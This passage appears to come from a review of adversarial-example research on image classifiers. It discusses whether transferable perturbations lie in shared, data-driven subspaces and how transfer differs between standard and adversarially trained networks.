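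After training on these images, both classifiers were still easy to fool, but not with the same perturbations. An ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. The classifiers had the same data and inputs, so the difference came from what each could compute. Refitting coefficients probably wouldn't have helped much, since there is no reason to expect a dictionary learned on the linear classifier to include an atom for those two pixels. An attacker who wants to fool both classifiers has to combine the two perturbations.

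For ordinary networks, there is good evidence that perturbations contain real patterns from the data. In the best-known experiment of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the researchers perturbed images until a network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network learned to classify clean images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify the class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) replicated this on CIFAR-10. The experiment explains how perturbations can transfer between networks, since a second network is likely to learn the same patterns, but it doesn't show that those patterns span a small subspace.

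*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of the data as a cause. It uses an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the class with the largest total is correct. The networks have fewer hidden units than classes, so they have to store the classes as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Changing the evidence for one class then also changes the scores of others, and an attacker can use this interference.

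In the linear version of these networks, the best l2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is a multiple of

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the first layer's weight matrix and w_j and w_k are the output weights of the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. The formula also implies that every best perturbation is a weighted sum of the rows of W_e. With 90 classes and 30 hidden units, a dictionary of 30 atoms would therefore be enough for every input, and the first claim holds exactly.

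How far the second claim holds depends on how similarly different networks arrange their classes. Correlations between the inputs limit the possible arrangements. In an artificial task used by Stevinson and colleagues, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in different networks became more alike. The data can thus produce the overlap, but only if they have enough structure to lead separate networks to the same solution. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted interference patterns in vision transformers tested on real images.

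*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that retraining a network on a modified version of MNIST or CIFAR-10 can change its robustness completely. This shows that the data affect how large a perturbation has to be, but the result doesn't show which directions networks share.

### The data-driven adversarial space

Liu and Canu make all three claims together. They presented *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in December 2024, and the proceedings appeared in 2025. Their starting point is that most research studies the adversarial directions of individual images, although decision boundaries and data distributions belong to a whole dataset. They therefore learn one space per dataset, with perturbations of the form

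δ = φ(Dv)

where φ is their non-linear projection. The learning algorithm is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each stage without revising earlier ones, so it presumably adds one direction at a time. If so, the first ten atoms of a larger dictionary are also the ten-atom dictionary, and a single run is enough to show how success grows with M.

In their abstract, Liu and Canu report that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the space learned on one network is "model-agnostic" and the space learned on a standard network is a subset of the one learned on an adversarially trained network. They conclude that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. The abstract omits fooling rates, perturbation budgets, the number of directions, and whether the coefficients were refitted on each target.

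For linear subspaces, the subset claim would mean that every direction in the standard network's subspace also lies in the robust network's. A dictionary learned on the robust network could then produce every perturbation that the standard network's dictionary can, while the standard dictionary would lack some directions for attacking the robust network. The slower singular-value decay that Gupta and colleagues found after adversarial training is consistent with this. But learned subspaces never contain one another exactly, so testing the claim requires measuring how much of one lies in the other and comparing that with the overlap expected by chance.

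Neither finding, however strong, would establish that the data is the cause. Image classifiers trained on the same data usually share other features, such as convolutions or image patches, a cross-entropy loss and training by gradient descent. Any of these could also make their subspaces similar. To isolate the effect of the data, one would need to change the data, keep the architecture and training fixed, and check whether the subspace changes too. A model-agnostic space supports the other half of the argument, that the subspace stays the same when the network changes.

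The experiment with the two central pixels shows that this other half can fail, at least for classifiers that differ greatly in what they can compute. Some shared structure also seems to extend beyond a single dataset, since directions that Liu, Shi and colleagues learned from photographs of faces helped them attack a bird classifier. The data are probably a large part of the explanation, but calling them "the underlying cause" is too strong.

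### Sources and targets with adversarial training

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) examined how much the transfer of image-specific perturbations varies across standard and adversarially trained networks on the same dataset, ImageNet. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and took the standard versions from a public collection. To test transfer, they used both versions of four small architectures as sources and both versions of eight larger ones as targets.

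The attack, MIG, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and combines them with those from earlier steps. The l∞ budget was 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

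Adversarially trained sources did better than standard ones against both standard and adversarially trained targets, and their advantage was much larger against the adversarially trained targets. The pattern held within and between convolutional networks and vision transformers. All these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the data alone can't explain the differences, and the training method also matters.

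Transfer from robust to standard networks works better than the reverse, but the difference between 26.6% and 48.1% is more likely to come from the targets than from the subset relation Liu and Canu claim. Adversarially trained networks tolerate larger perturbations, and for a one-step l2 attack on flat boundaries, perturbation transfer depends on the cosine between the two gradients, which is the same in both directions.

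A simpler model fits the table without requiring one subspace to contain the other. Suppose each network's gradient has one part common to all networks and another unrelated to the other networks' gradients. As an invented example, let the common part make up 4% of the squared length in standard networks and 36% in adversarially trained (robust) ones. The cosine is then 0.04 between two standard networks, 0.12 between a standard and a robust one, and 0.36 between two robust ones, so switching to a robust source triples the cosine for either kind of target. Robust networks could therefore be better sources because more of their gradient is common to all networks, not because their subspaces are larger.

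Awad and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of image content. In an ostrich image, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard network relied on feather texture and patches of background. They suggest that different networks agree more on features like the head, body and legs. Some pairs of closely related standard networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, also transferred well, which they attribute to similar internal features.

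The large budget weakens these conclusions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that untargeted attacks at 16/255 may lower accuracy by damaging the image, without exploiting any direction the networks share. The adversarially trained networks were trained against perturbations of only 2/255, and a direct PGD attack at 5/255 already cut the accuracy of each to below 13%. They also classified only 50% to 72% of clean images correctly, and the table counts the mistakes they make without an attack as successes for the attack. This affects comparisons between the two columns more than those within a column.

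Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend a budget of 4/255 and test only images that every network classifies correctly before the attack. They also use plain PGD, so that a good result can't come from an attack designed to transfer. The main pattern held under these conditions, so it doesn't depend on the large budget. Perturbations still transferred between adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures, but transfer could be weak between a standard and a robust network with the same architecture.

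Other studies have also found that standard sources do poorly against robust targets. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites earlier work in which perturbations from standard networks did not transfer to adversarially trained ones. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017. Adversarial training only increased the distance between their MNIST network's boundary and the source's from 0.32 to 0.63, and perturbations of length 5 easily crossed both boundaries. They suspected that the defences of the time mostly damaged the gradients that attackers use and left the boundary where it was.

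A more robust network isn't necessarily a better source. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their robustness to a strong white-box attack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a source. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten networks, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so a moderate effect remains possible. The result is compatible with that of Awad and colleagues, who compared networks with and without adversarial training rather than networks of varying robustness. An attacker might therefore gain from learning a dictionary on an adversarially trained source, without having to find the most robust one.
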